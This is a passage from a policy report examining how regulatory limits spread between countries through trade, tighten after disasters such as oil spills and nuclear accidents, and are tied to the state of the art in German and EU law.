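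Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons may face the same choice if the talks fail in 2028. A separate treaty could set a clear standard and bind its members, but it would do less to protect them from the weapons of countries that stayed out. Landmine campaigners could at least point to land cleared and stocks destroyed in member countries, whatever the great powers did. If the worst danger from autonomous weapons comes from a few advanced armed forces, a treaty without them will achieve much less unless the stigma it creates changes how they behave.

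## Statistical studies of whether strict rules spread between countries

Strict rules can spread through trade to countries that never agreed to them, because companies there meet the rules of large, strict markets in order to sell in them. The political scientist David Vogel named this process "trading up" in *Trading Up* (1995).

### California, Brussels and the conditions for trading up

Vogel's leading example was California, and many scholars call the process the California effect. According to the consultancy MJBA (2018), the state created county air pollution districts in 1947 and let them set standards for emission control devices in 1957. In 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission limits for new vehicles, but it let California apply for a waiver because the state already had limits. The EPA must now grant a waiver unless it finds one of a few specified faults,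 such as California having no compelling need for separate rules. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's limits if they copy them exactly, so manufacturers never face more than two sets of rules. Congress voted in 2025 to cancel three of the waivers.

A carmaker that wants to sell in California has to build cars that meet the state's limits. If making two versions is expensive, it may sell the cleaner one everywhere. Having paid for the technology, it may also want its own government to impose the same limits, so that its rivals at home have to pay too.

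German carmakers had reached this position by the 1980s. Half of the cars that Germany exported to the United States went to California, according to Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) in *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, and the manufacturers joined environmentalists in lobbying for strict limits across the European Community. France exported few cars to the United States, so it had much less to gain, and it vetoed a German and British proposal that Europe adopt the American standards, according to Saikawa (2013) in *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards*.

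The legal scholar Anu Bradford made a similar argument about the European Union in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She expects a market's rules to spread abroad if five conditions hold:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
- Its government has the expertise and authority to write rules and enforce them.
- It chooses strict rules.
- The rules protect people who cannot easily move. A bank can shift its trading to another city to avoid a tax, but a phone company cannot shift European customers to another continent.
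- Making separate versions for different markets is costly or impractical.

After the EU required USB-C charging ports in 2022, Apple adopted them for later iPhones worldwide, as Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) note in *Global Policy Spillovers*. Apple's customers outside the EU got the new port whether or not their own governments required it.

Vogel's argument works best for rules about the product itself. A border inspector can test a car's exhaust but cannot tell from the car how its maker treated the workers. World trade rules also make it easier for a country to refuse a product for what it is than for how it was made.

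### Measuring the strictness of a country's customers

To test whether trade spreads rules, researchers measure how strict the rules are in the countries that each country sells to. They score every country's rules, then combine the scores of each country's customers, giving more weight to larger customers.

Suppose country A exports $800 million of cars to markets that score 5 and $200 million to markets that score 0. Country B exports $8 million and $2 million to the same markets. Weighted by sales, the average market score is 4 for both countries. If researchers instead multiply the sales to each market, in millions of dollars, by its score and add the results, A gets 4,000 and B gets 40. Researchers who use this total assume that a large export industry puts more pressure on its government than a small one, even if both sell to equally strict markets.

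In *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (2012), Perkins and Neumayer used the second method to study car emission limits. Greenhill and colleagues used the average to study labour rights, and Saikawa used the share of a country's car exports that went to countries with emission standards.

| Study | Countries and years | Rule measured | Association with customers' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
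| Perkins and Neumayer | Up to 147 developing countries, 1993–2008 | Strictness of car emission limits, from 0 (weaker than Euro 1) to 4 (Euro 4) | Positive, including when they compared each country with its own past |
| Saikawa | 129 countries, 1980–2000 | First adoption of standards at least as strict as Euro 1 or its American or Japanese equivalent | Positive in rich and developing countries |
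| Greenhill and colleagues | 90 developing countries, 1986–2002 | Rights to form unions and bargain collectively, in law and in practice | Clear for laws, weak for practice |

The estimated effects on car standards were large. In one of Perkins and Neumayer's models, a country with a 20 per cent chance of having reached a given Euro level would have a 32 per cent chance if its export score were one standard deviation higher. Saikawa's estimates imply that a country with a 1 per cent chance of adopting standards in a given year would have a nearly 6 per cent chance if all of its car exports, rather than none, went to countries with standards. She also found that countries were more likely to adopt standards when their exporters had a weak position in foreign markets, which she interprets as pressure from rival exporters. Her rough measure of domestic vehicle pollution did not predict adoption.

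Of the two car studies, only Perkins and Neumayer's bears directly on whether limits tighten after adoption, because it tracked countries as they moved from Euro 1 to Euro 4 standards. Saikawa removed each country from the data once it had adopted its first standards.

Earlier researchers had usually measured a country's total trade, and their results were mixed, possibly because total trade includes sales to countries with lax rules. Greenhill and colleagues found no significant link between a country's total trade and its labour laws, but they did find a link between its labour laws and those of the countries that bought its exports.

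### Rich countries trade more and regulate more

Wealth could produce these associations even if trade had no influence on rules. In a hypothetical group of 100 richer countries, 80 export cars to strict markets and 80 have strict rules, but the two are unrelated. In a group of 100 poorer countries, both numbers are 20, and the two are again unrelated. Across both groups, 68 of the 100 exporters have strict rules (64 richer and 4 poorer), compared with 32 of the 100 non-exporters. Exporting therefore appears to double the chance of strict rules, although it has no effect in this example.

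Researchers partly control for wealth by comparing countries with similar incomes. Perkins and Neumayer also compared each country with itself over time, which removes the effect of differences that stay constant, such as geography. But as a country grows richer, its factories may start to export cars and, at the same time, its citizens may become less willing to tolerate smog. The study controlled for average income in each year, though income is only a rough guide to what voters want or what officials can enforce.

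Exports that come before stricter standards may also not be their cause. A government that plans to build an export industry may tighten its standards in preparation, so the plan would explain both the exports and the rules. Perkins and Neumayer used the previous year's exports to predict each year's standards, but governments make industrial plans much more than a year ahead.

Greenhill and colleagues tested another explanation, that buyers in countries with good labour laws prefer suppliers with good labour laws. They replaced actual exports with exports predicted from distance, size, language and similar factors, which depend little on recent labour laws. The results barely changed. This is good evidence that buyers' preferences are not the main explanation, but weaker evidence against wealth. The researchers mostly compared countries with one another. When they compared each country only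 with its own past, they reported significant results from a calculation that left out income and population.

The cause is hard to identify even for a single country such as China. Saikawa interviewed Chinese car managers, researchers and officials in 2008 and 2009, and concluded that export pressure had helped persuade the government to adopt European standards in 2000. But in *Environmental Standards as a Strategy of International Technology Transfer*, Saikawa and Urpelainen argue that exports cannot explain the decision, because Chinese manufacturers could not yet compete abroad. They propose that a developing country with many foreign-owned car factories can use emission standards to make the owners bring in better technology. They found that foreign investment in car making made a country much more likely to adopt standards. Perkins and Neumayer found a similar link when they compared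 countries in 2008, but not when they followed countries over time, for which their investment data had many gaps.

Holzinger and Sommerer's *'Race to the Bottom' or 'Race to Brussels'?* found that environmental standards in 24 countries rose between 1970 and 2005. The cause of this rise in Europe is less clear. According to Perkins and Neumayer, other studies of 24 mostly European countries found at best ambiguous evidence that trade had made their policies more alike. Common rules made by institutions such as the EU seemed to matter more.

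### Following the cars instead of the laws

Ito and colleagues largely avoided the problem of wealth by studying cars that the same companies sold in the same country, the United States. In 2009 Japan began giving buyers of new cars about $700 to $1,500 if the model beat a fuel-economy target for its weight. Japanese manufacturers also sold some of their American models in Japan, and only those models could earn the subsidy.

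Before 2009, the fuel economy of car models sold in both the United States and Japan moved in parallel with that of American-market models not sold in Japan. Afterwards, the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65 per cent more in the United States than the others did. American manufacturers sold very few cars in Japan, and their models showed no such difference, so a general trend among internationally sold cars is unlikely to explain the result.

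In Japan the subsidy improved the affected models by an estimated 25.2 per cent, so about a third of the improvement reached the American versions. The effect was larger for models that companies built mainly in one place, which supports the idea that separate versions are costly. Manufacturers still built different versions for the two markets.

The American share of the benefit was large because Americans bought more of these cars than the Japanese did and drove each one more than three times as far. The researchers estimate that the two countries' combined cut in carbon dioxide was 5.4 times the cut in Japan alone, or 4.0 times once they allowed for competitors' reactions. The American cut required no change in American law. But the policy was a subsidy, and companies might respond differently to a legal limit. The study also does not show whether cleaner products make foreign governments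 more likely to tighten their own rules, or less likely because doing so seems unnecessary.

### Where strict rules moved the harm or changed only the law

California's influence looks much weaker outside vehicle standards. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, examined the cost of pollution control in American states from 1977 to 1994 and found that California played "at best a minor role". Their measure covered pollution control in general, so the result is compatible with Vogel's account of cars, but it suggests that his best-known example is unusually favourable to his theory.

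A strict rule can also shift harm to countries with laxer rules. Emission limits for new cars, for example, do little to stop the export of used ones. UNEP estimated in 2020 that the EU, Japan and the United States had exported 14 million used cars and other light vehicles between 2015 and 2018, about 80 per cent of them to low- and middle-income countries.

Mexico opened its market to many used American cars in 2005, and about 2.5 million crossed the border in three years. The economists Lucas Davis and Matthew Kahn (2010) found that these cars were dirtier than the average American car but cleaner than the average Mexican one, so average emissions per car fell in both countries. But total greenhouse gas emissions rose, because cars that Americans might have scrapped stayed on the road in Mexico.

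The trade in used batteries is a clearer case of harm. When the United States tightened its limit on lead in the air in 2009, exports of used batteries to Mexico increased and Mexican recycling plants expanded. Shinsuke Tanaka, Kensuke Teshima and Eric Verhoogen (2022) found that the health of newborns near those plants then worsened. The American limit applied to the air around a factory, so companies could avoid it by moving the work abroad.

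Companies can also keep making a product for export after their own country bans its use. In 2018 companies in the EU, which then included Britain, notified authorities of plans to export more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides containing substances banned on European fields, according to the campaign group Public Eye and Greenpeace's investigative unit, Unearthed. A pesticide maker can keep selling a banned product abroad without developing a second version, so it avoids the cost that encourages carmakers to standardise.

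Governments may also copy a strict law without enforcing it. Greenhill and colleagues scored labour rights by checking reports from the US State Department, the International Labour Organization and a trade union federation for 37 types of violation. They separated bad laws, such as a ban on strikes, from bad practice, such as violence against union leaders. A one-point improvement in the average law score of the countries it exported to was associated with an improvement of about 0.3 points in a country's own law score three years later. For practice, the figure was 0.13, and that link disappeared when they allowed for changes that affected all countries in a given year.

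Labour standards in developing countries fell slightly on average over the period, both in law and in practice. Trade may have slowed the decline without stopping it. In some cases trade may have contributed to it, because a sizeable minority of the countries exported mainly to places with lower average standards than their own. Holzinger, Knill and Sommerer (2008) stress that the direction of change matters as well as convergence, because countries can also become more alike by loosening their rules.

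The car studies recorded only the rules that countries had adopted. Perkins and Neumayer point out that advanced emission controls need cleaner fuel to work reliably, so a country that adopts Euro 4 without improving its petrol and diesel may cut emissions much less than its score suggests.

### Young's patterns of treaty change

Trade studies compare countries, whereas other researchers compare treaties to learn why some develop and others stall. Oran Young, in *Institutional Dynamics*, published in 2010, identifies five patterns in environmental regimes, the sets of rules and institutions that govern a problem:

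- In progressive development, a regime grows stronger in a fairly steady series of steps. Young's example is the protection of the ozone layer.
- Punctuated equilibrium means long quiet periods broken by bursts of change, as in Antarctica, where governments agreed in 1991 to ban mining.
- Arrested development describes a regime that starts but then fails to make much progress. Young put climate change in this group.
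- Diversion occurs when a regime comes to serve a purpose different from its original one. Governments set up the whaling commission in 1946 to manage an industry, but from the 1980s it banned commercial whaling.
- Collapse is the end of a regime that once worked, such as the treaty on northern fur seals, which lapsed in the 1980s.

Young explains these patterns by how well a regime's internal features, such as flexibility, monitoring and funding, suit its circumstances, such as the nature of the problem, politics, the economy and new technology. A flexible treaty may therefore stall if its members' interests are opposed, and an invention may revive a treaty that has stalled.

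The patterns are useful descriptions, but a single case of each cannot show how common it is or what causes it. They also do not correspond neatly to tightening and loosening. Young classes whaling as diversion, for example, even though the ban made the limit much stricter. A regime can also change category. Governments adopted the Paris Agreement five years after the book appeared, so climate policy might now look more like punctuated equilibrium.

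### What treaty databases can and cannot show

Young also helped build the International Regimes Database, which he analysed with Helmut Breitmeier and Michael Zürn in a 2006 book. The database covers 23 environmental regimes. Experts, usually two per regime, answered a standard set of questions about each regime's rules and effects. A parallel project by researchers in Oslo and Seattle covered 14 regimes, which they divided into phases and components to get more cases.

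Both teams concluded that regimes generally make a difference. Their published analyses mostly try to explain effectiveness, meaning how far a regime changes behaviour or helps to solve a problem, rather than whether its limits later become stricter. A treaty can work well even if its limits never change, and members may ignore limits that are repeatedly tightened.

The cases also came from regimes that scholars already knew well, which favours prominent regimes. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist, reduced this bias by drawing 234 agreements at random from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering the environment, economics, human rights and security. Her coders recorded how governments had designed each agreement, including features such as voting rules and escape clauses, but did not track its limits over time.

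The largest list of environmental agreements, which Ronald Mitchell maintains at the University of Oregon, contains more than 1,300 agreements among three or more countries, including protocols and amendments. The number of amendments to a treaty would be a misleading measure of how much it has tightened. The London Protocol's 2006 amendment loosened its ban on dumping, and a count of amendments would leave out many of the Montreal Protocol's most important steps, which were adjustments.

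A better study would draw treaties at random, record each one's first limit, and have people who did not know the treaty's voting rule judge whether each later change made the limit stricter or looser. It would need many more cases than the existing expert databases contain. If 12 of 23 regimes allowed voting and 5 of those tightened, compared with 2 of the other 11, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in favour of voting more than one time in five. With 50 treaties in each group, 20 of which tightened under voting and 10 under consensus, chance alone would produce such a gap about one time in forty.

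Governments choose their own voting rules, and even a large random sample of treaties would not correct for that. Researchers would also need to measure what governments wanted when they wrote each treaty, perhaps from negotiating records, and compare treaties whose founders had similar aims but chose different rules.

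## Disasters as a cause of stricter maritime and industrial rules

Governments' aims for a treaty usually change slowly, but a shipwreck can change them within weeks. Psaraftis (2002) wrote in *Maritime Safety* that major disasters had driven most regulation of safety at sea, even though officials liked to call their policies "proactive". If he is right, and the same holds for other technologies, weak limits tighten mainly after a disaster.

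### Five shipwrecks

| Accident | Main change in international rules | Adopted | In force | Years from accident to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic*, April 1912 | Lifeboat places for everyone on passenger ships | January 1914 | Never, but a 1929 successor took effect in 1933 | 21 |
| *Torrey Canyon*, March 1967 | Stricter limits on oil discharges, and separate ballast tanks in large new tankers | November 1973 | October 1983, with changes made in 1978 | 16.5 |
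| *Exxon Valdez*, March 1989 | Double hulls for new tankers | March 1992 | July 1993 | 4.3 |
| *Erika*, December 1999 | Most single-hull tankers to retire by 2015 | April 2001 | September 2002 | 2.7 |
| *Prestige*, November 2002 | Main retirement date moved to 2010 | December 2003 | April 2005 | 2.4 |

The *Titanic* complied with the law on lifeboats. British rules required 16 boats on any ship above 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic*, more than four times that size, carried 20, with places for about half the people on board. The requirement had stayed the same while ships grew. The 1914 convention on safety of life at sea made lifeboat drills standard, according to HM Coastguard's *How the loss of RMS Titanic changed safety at sea*. *The International Conference on Safety of Life at Sea, 1914* (Phillips and Sirkar, 2012) explains that the convention was due to take effect in July 1915, but many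 countries suspended ratification when war broke out. Britain still put the convention's lifeboat rule into its own law.

The wreck of the *Torrey Canyon* off Cornwall is less directly connected with the 1973 pollution convention, MARPOL. Much of that treaty dealt with oil that crews discharged deliberately while cleaning tanks, which had nothing to do with the wreck. Too few countries ratified it for it to take effect, and governments revised it in 1978 after another series of tanker accidents.

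After the *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska, the United States acted before other countries, passing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which required single-hull tankers to leave American waters by 2015. A double hull puts a second steel wall between the oil and the sea, so a ship can tear its outer hull without losing cargo. The IMO adopted a similar rule two years later. Owners could wait until existing tankers were as old as 30 before converting or retiring them, because shipyards could not replace the whole fleet at once, according to IMO's *Construction Requirements for Oil Tankers*.

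The time between an accident and the resulting rule fell sharply, partly because of tacit acceptance. But the task also became easier. Governments had to write whole treaties in 1914 and 1973, whereas after the *Erika* and *Prestige* accidents they mainly brought forward deadlines in an existing treaty.

### From the *Prestige* to a binding deadline

The *Prestige*, a single-hull tanker carrying heavy fuel oil, broke up and sank off north-western Spain in November 2002. According to edie, the faster timetable that governments had agreed after the *Erika* was already in force, although an IMO page gives a date one year later for its entry into force. After the sinking, some politicians wanted an immediate ban on single-hull tankers.

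In April 2003 the fifteen members of the European Union took the issue of single-hull tankers to the IMO, according to Steamship Mutual's *Single Hull Tanker Phase Out* (2003). The EU's own restrictions on these ships took effect that October, so governments at the IMO had to either accept a faster global timetable or let European rules diverge from the global ones. In December the IMO's environment committee moved the main phase-out deadline from 2015 to 2010 and banned most single-hull tankers from carrying heavy oil. Too few governments objected by the October 2004 deadline to block the new rules, which took effect on 5 April 2005.

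Some exceptions survived. The country where a tanker was registered could let certain ships continue until 2015 or their twenty-fifth birthday, whichever came first.

Efthimios Mitropoulos, then head of the IMO, told MarineLink that the treaty already contained the principle of retiring single-hull tankers and that the *Prestige* only brought the date forward. The affected ships had to retire about five years sooner. Governments had already adopted double hulls ten years before the accident, so it did not prompt that decision.

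The amount of oil the rules kept out of the sea is harder to estimate. The National Research Council's *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998) found that spills had decreased over the previous five years but warned against complacency. Only a minority of tankers had double hulls by then, so other causes, such as greater liability for spills, probably explain much of that early decrease.

### Seveso and Bhopal

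In July 1976 a chemical plant near Seveso, in northern Italy, released a cloud containing dioxin. It killed nobody immediately, but many children developed severe skin lesions and the authorities evacuated more than 700 people. Local officials did not learn for days what the cloud contained.

The European Community adopted a directive on major industrial hazards in June 1982, and member states had to apply it from January 1984. Operators of dangerous plants had to identify what could go wrong and prepare emergency plans, and neighbours had to be told what to do in an accident. Community officials could draw on work in Britain, which had been developing similar controls since an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974.

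The Community extended the directive after later accidents. In December 1984 a leak of methyl isocyanate from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people within days and many more later. In 1987 the Community lowered the quantity of that chemical at which a plant faced the strictest duties. In 1988 it extended the rules to more chemical warehouses, after a warehouse fire near Basel poisoned the Rhine. A new directive in 1996 added rules on safety management and land-use planning. Amendments in 2003 followed a cyanide spill in Romania, a fireworks explosion in the Netherlands and a fertiliser explosion in France. The EU wrote the latest version, from 2012, to match a change in how it classified chemicals rather than in response to an accident.

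India passed a general environmental protection law in 1986 and added rules on hazardous processes to its factory law the next year. The United States began requiring companies to publish how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. International law changed much less. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on major industrial accidents in 1993, nine years after Bhopal, and only about twenty countries have ratified it. A chemical plant stays in one country, so governments elsewhere had less reason to demand common rules for plants than for tankers that visited their coasts.

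### The Swiss proposal after Fukushima

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 forced more than 160,000 people from their homes. In December 2013 Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty under which countries report on their nuclear plants and question one another's reports. The amendment would have required countries to design plants to prevent accidents and avoid long-term off-site contamination. The difficult part was a sentence stating that these objectives "shall also be applied to existing plants".

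Two-thirds of the parties voting in April 2014 agreed to hold a conference on the proposal. The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015 and decided to proceed by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015). If consensus failed, the convention would have allowed two-thirds of all parties (52 of the 77) to adopt an amendment. But the amendment would have bound only countries that ratified it, and the conference's president, Rafael Grossi, said such a split system would be "a clear loss".

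The United States and Russia opposed the amendment, according to diplomats cited in *U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015). Opponents argued that ratification would take years and delay practical improvements. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss nuclear regulator, thought some governments could not have got the amendment through their parliaments and many feared the cost of refitting old plants.

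The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. It sets much the same objective for new plants. For existing plants, it asks for regular safety assessments and "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements. Countries must also use their national reports to describe what they have done. At the review meeting in April 2026, countries recalled their commitment to these principles and said the reports showed continued alignment with them, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). Thirteen of the 98 parties submitted no report, though none of the thirteen has a nuclear power plant.

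After Fukushima, safety practices changed more than the treaty did. Most countries with nuclear plants reassessed the plants' safety or committed to doing so, and American companies spent billions of dollars on improvements. In 2014 the EU wrote an objective similar to the failed amendment's into binding law. The amendment's failure is therefore evidence that a disaster may not lead to a tighter international limit, but not that Fukushima left safety unchanged.

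Governments responded faster to the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. By September they had adopted one convention on early notice of nuclear accidents and another on providing help. Notifying neighbouring countries costs far less than rebuilding a reactor, which may help explain the speed.

### Disasters without rules and rules without disasters

*Comparative Analysis Of Approaches To Personnel Fatigue Management In Transport Ergatic Systems* includes a list that matches wrecks with rules. Such lists make the link look stronger than it is because they omit wrecks that were not followed by new rules. In March 1987, the British ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Belgium, killing 193 people. The disaster led to changes in ferry rules and contributed to an international code on safety management. Nine months later, the Philippine ferry *Doña Paz* collided with a tanker, and more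 than 4,000 people died, but this had no comparable effect on the rules. The *Doña Paz* was on a domestic voyage, which the main safety convention did not cover, and the Philippines had less influence at the IMO than Britain.

The amount of oil spilled is also a poor predictor of the regulatory response. The *Atlantic Empress* lost about 287,000 tonnes off Tobago in 1979, nearly eight times as much as the *Exxon Valdez*, but little of it reached a coast.

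Governments have also tightened many limits without a disaster. No single accident preceded the successive cuts in aircraft noise, car exhaust or the sulphur in ships' fuel. These harms accumulate gradually, and officials can measure them every year. Officials have little to measure before a rare accident, which may be why rules on such accidents depend more on disasters.

### When an accident changes policy

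Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, rare and harmful event that draws attention to a problem. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States and found that the response depended partly on who was already working on the problem. According to a summary on MIT OpenCourseWare, earthquake specialists formed a cohesive coalition that pressed for preventive measures, whereas debate after hurricanes concentrated on relief. When people could blame someone, as with oil spills and nuclear accidents, a convincing account of the cause also mattered.

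A disaster is also more likely to lead to stricter rules if a proposal is ready. The United States had proposed double bottoms for tankers at international conferences in 1973 and 1978, but other governments had refused. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for about fourteen years before the *Exxon Valdez* spill ended the deadlock. While the public was still angry about the spill, campaigners could therefore demand measures that engineers and lawyers had already worked out.

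Switzerland had a proposal ready after Fukushima, and it was well known that a tsunami had disabled the plant, but the proposal lacked the support of countries with large nuclear industries. Birkland's conditions help explain why an issue gets attention, but attention is less useful when the governments that must agree would bear much of the cost. The explanation also risks being circular, because historians who know that a rule changed can usually find somebody who had proposed it. A better test would list the proposals in circulation before each accident and count how many of them governments later adopted.

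*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) is one of the few statistical tests of whether disasters lead to stricter rules. Kahn examined 380 environmental votes in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen concerned bills that followed Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident or the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, New York. He compared each member's votes on these bills with their votes on other environmental bills that year. On average, members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to support the environmental side on the post-disaster bills.

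Kahn argues that committed environmentalists used disasters to propose more than most members of Congress would accept. Sponsors of the post-disaster bills had voted for the environmental side about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for sponsors of other bills. Eight months after Three Mile Island, the House rejected a six-month pause in permits for new nuclear plants by 254 votes to 135. The same day, it voted 217 to 161 to make the regulator report which reactors met particular safety rules.

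Kahn measured votes, not the strictness of the laws that passed, so the result does not show that disasters fail to tighten rules. He took the votes from an environmental scorecard that left out some measures almost everyone supported, such as extra money for training nuclear inspectors, which passed by 350 to 10. His figures do suggest that the opportunity to tighten rules after a disaster is short, since coverage of the disasters in the *New York Times* had fallen to nothing after three years.

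### Rules that fit the last accident

Psaraftis complained that governments responded to wrecks by redesigning ships when people had caused most of the accidents. American investigators blamed the *Exxon Valdez* grounding partly on a tired officer and on the captain's drinking, though no court established the latter. They later proposed banning any alcohol in the blood of transport workers on duty. That proposal was not adopted, while double hulls became compulsory. After the ferry *Estonia* sank in 1994, killing 852 people, several northern European countries required ferries to stay afloat with half a metre of water on the car deck. Psaraftis doubted that such rules addressed the decisions by captains and crews that had contributed to the losses.

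His criticism goes too far in one respect. A double hull can keep oil in the ship whatever caused the grounding, and it may be easier to change a hull than to prevent every mistake by a tired crew. The safety management code that followed the *Herald of Free Enterprise* also dealt with how companies run their ships. But governments that wait for accidents learn most about the kind that has just happened, and may neglect a more likely kind.

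Waiting for a disaster before tightening the rules also works only if society survives the first one able to learn from it. Suppose a technology has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a new rule would halve that chance. The chance of at least one disaster in 50 years is 64 per cent if governments adopt the rule only after a disaster, and about 40 per cent if they adopt it at the start. A rule adopted after an oil spill can still prevent later spills, but it would come too late if the first disaster were irreversible. Near misses, perhaps including the AI incidents of 2026, can provide a warning with less harm, but they may also attract less attention.

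### Formal safety assessment

The IMO has tried to act before disasters happen through formal safety assessment, a method Britain proposed in 1993. The IMO approved guidelines for it in 2002. Analysts list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each accident would be, devise possible rules, compare their costs and benefits, and make recommendations. If a rule would cost $500,000 over a ship's life and reduce the expected number of deaths from 0.3 to 0.1, it costs $2.5 million per life saved. Analysts have commonly recommended measures that cost less than about $3 million per life saved.

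According to IMO's *Formal Safety Assessment*, even this method developed partly in response to a disaster, the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Its first major use at the IMO was a study of bulk carriers, after more than 500 accidents involving these ships had killed over 2,000 people since 1978, according to MarineLink's *Key risks to bulk carriers are identified as side shell failure*. An inquiry into the loss of one ship prompted Britain to start the study.

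Several assessments of bulk carriers supported a second layer of steel along the ship's sides, and in December 2002 the IMO's safety committee decided to make it compulsory for large new ships. Greece, a major shipowning country, questioned the studies and commissioned its own. The Motorship's *Double side skin no longer mandated for bulk carriers* reports that the committee dropped the requirement in 2004 by 32 votes to 22, with 15 abstentions. The studies had not settled the dispute over cost, and analysts who made different assumptions could reach different answers. Kontovas and Psaraftis later identified possible pitfalls at every step of the assessment method, and the IMO arranged for experts to review studies before its committees relied on them.

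IACS, the association of ship classification societies, is more positive about Formal Safety Assessment in *Proposals for increasing the visibility of Formal Safety Assessment at IMO* (2026). It credits other recommendations from the bulk carrier studies with reducing risk as predicted, and mentions recent work on fires aboard ferries and container ships. Its members inspect ships and carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in the method's reputation. Risk may also have fallen because owners scrapped old ships.

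IACS's list includes assessments of gas carriers and cruise ships that came from a research project rather than an accident inquiry. These are closer to the original aim of acting before a disaster, but they still depend on estimates of how often things go wrong. Analysts can make those estimates more confidently for ships, which have decades of casualty records, than for a technology that has not yet had a serious accident.

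## Legal clauses that tie a limit to the state of the art

Nearly every change described so far needed a new decision, such as a vote, an amendment or a deadline brought forward after a shipwreck. A state-of-the-art clause can in principle tighten a limit without one, because it requires the best current practice instead of setting a fixed number. In the opening example, an invention let factories cut their emissions to 60 units while the cap stayed at 100. If the law had required them to match the best available process, their limit would have fallen to 60 with no change to the text. But someone would still have had to find out that the invention worked, decide that it counted as available, and tell each factory.

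### Three levels of strictness in German law

The classic analysis of such clauses is the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). In 1972 German authorities issued the first construction permit for a prototype fast breeder reactor at Kalkar, and a nearby farm owner sued. The Atomic Energy Act allowed authorities to license a reactor only if the operator took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. A lower court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria.

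The Constitutional Court upheld the law and compared three ways lawmakers can refer to technical progress. To see how they differ, suppose that most factories use a filter that limits emissions to 100 units, while a few advanced factories use a process that limits them to 60. New research shows that emissions above 20 damage health, but nobody can yet build a factory that clean.

| Legal standard | What officials must establish | Limit in the example |
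|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | What most practitioners accept | 100 |
| State of technology | What the most advanced techniques achieve, even if few plants use them | 60 |
| State of science and technology | What precautions current science considers necessary | 20, so no licence yet |

Officials can easily apply the first standard, which refers to generally accepted rules, but it lags behind new techniques. The second reduces the lag but makes it harder for officials and judges to establish the facts. The judges held that, under the third, authorities must refuse a licence if engineers cannot yet provide a precaution that science shows to be necessary. A clause of this kind can therefore push engineers to develop new technology.

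The judges accepted some vagueness for the sake of flexibility, and called rigid rules a "regression at the expense of safety". They left the constant adjustment of safety measures to the executive, which they thought better equipped for it than parliament. Later courts have declined to replace the executive's judgement of scientific disputes with their own, according to case law quoted in a legal brief published by IPPNW, a doctors' organisation. A neighbour who thinks the authorities have fallen behind the science may therefore get little help from the courts.

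### Who has to update the numbers

An engineer needs to know what "the best available technique" emits to design a chimney that meets it, so regulators usually convert the clause into numbers. The limit then no longer tightens automatically as techniques improve, because each number stays in force until someone changes it.

Large industrial plants in the European Union must use the best available techniques. The European Commission brings together governments, industry and campaign groups to write a reference document for each industry, and the emission levels in its conclusions are binding. Plants must generally meet new limits within four years of each set of conclusions (Tavakoli, 2026, *Industrial Emissions Directive 2.0*). *Directive (EU) 2024/1785* (2024), which revised the system, aims for a review of each document every eight years.

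This timetable is slow even if everyone keeps to it. If a technique is proven just after one document is published, the next may not appear for eight years, and existing plants then have four years to comply. Twelve years can therefore pass before the technique affects their limits, or sixteen for plants that qualify for extra time because they are making deep changes.

The 2024 revision also changed how officials set permit limits. The documents usually give emission levels as a range, and officials had often set limits at its laxest end. If the range was 50 to 150 units, a plant that could achieve 70 might still receive a limit of 150. Officials must now set the strictest limit the plant can achieve, which would be 70 in this example. But they rely on the operator's own assessment, so the operator has a reason to understate what the plant can achieve. Officials may also allow emissions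 above the range if the cost of meeting it would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit, but they must reconsider these exemptions at least every four years.

Governments had to put the revision into national law by 1 July 2026 (European Parliament, *Industrial Emissions Directive*). By then the EU was already considering ways to ease it. In December 2025 the Commission proposed dropping a requirement for plans to transform plants by 2050 and giving operators more time to set up environmental management systems (Il Tempo, *Dal Green Deal agli Omnibus*, 2026). Member states backed a July 2030 deadline for these systems, three years later than in the 2024 text (The Brussels Times, *EU plans to cut red tape on batteries, emissions and data sharing*). As of September 2026, the European Parliament had to settle its own position before negotiations with it could begin (Eunews, *EU Council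 makes progress on the environmental omnibus packages*, 2026). These proposals mostly concern plans, reporting and deadlines, not the cycle for updating emission limits.

American water law has a similar clause but a much weaker record of tightening limits. The Clean Water Act of 1972 bases limits on the "best available technology economically achievable", and the EPA must evaluate them at least every five years, according to The Texas Tribune's *Environmental groups sue EPA over water pollution standards* (2023). The agency must also publish a plan for new and revised limits every two years, as its *Effluent Guidelines Program Plan 14* (2021) acknowledges. Yet the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, counted 40 of the 59 regulated industries with limits at least 30 years old, including 17 with limits from the 1970s, according to CMM's *Environmental Groups Sue EPA Over Water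 Pollution Regulations*. The limits for rubber manufacturing date from 1974, and the EPA had never revised them as of the group's 2024 list (Environmental Integrity Project, 2024).

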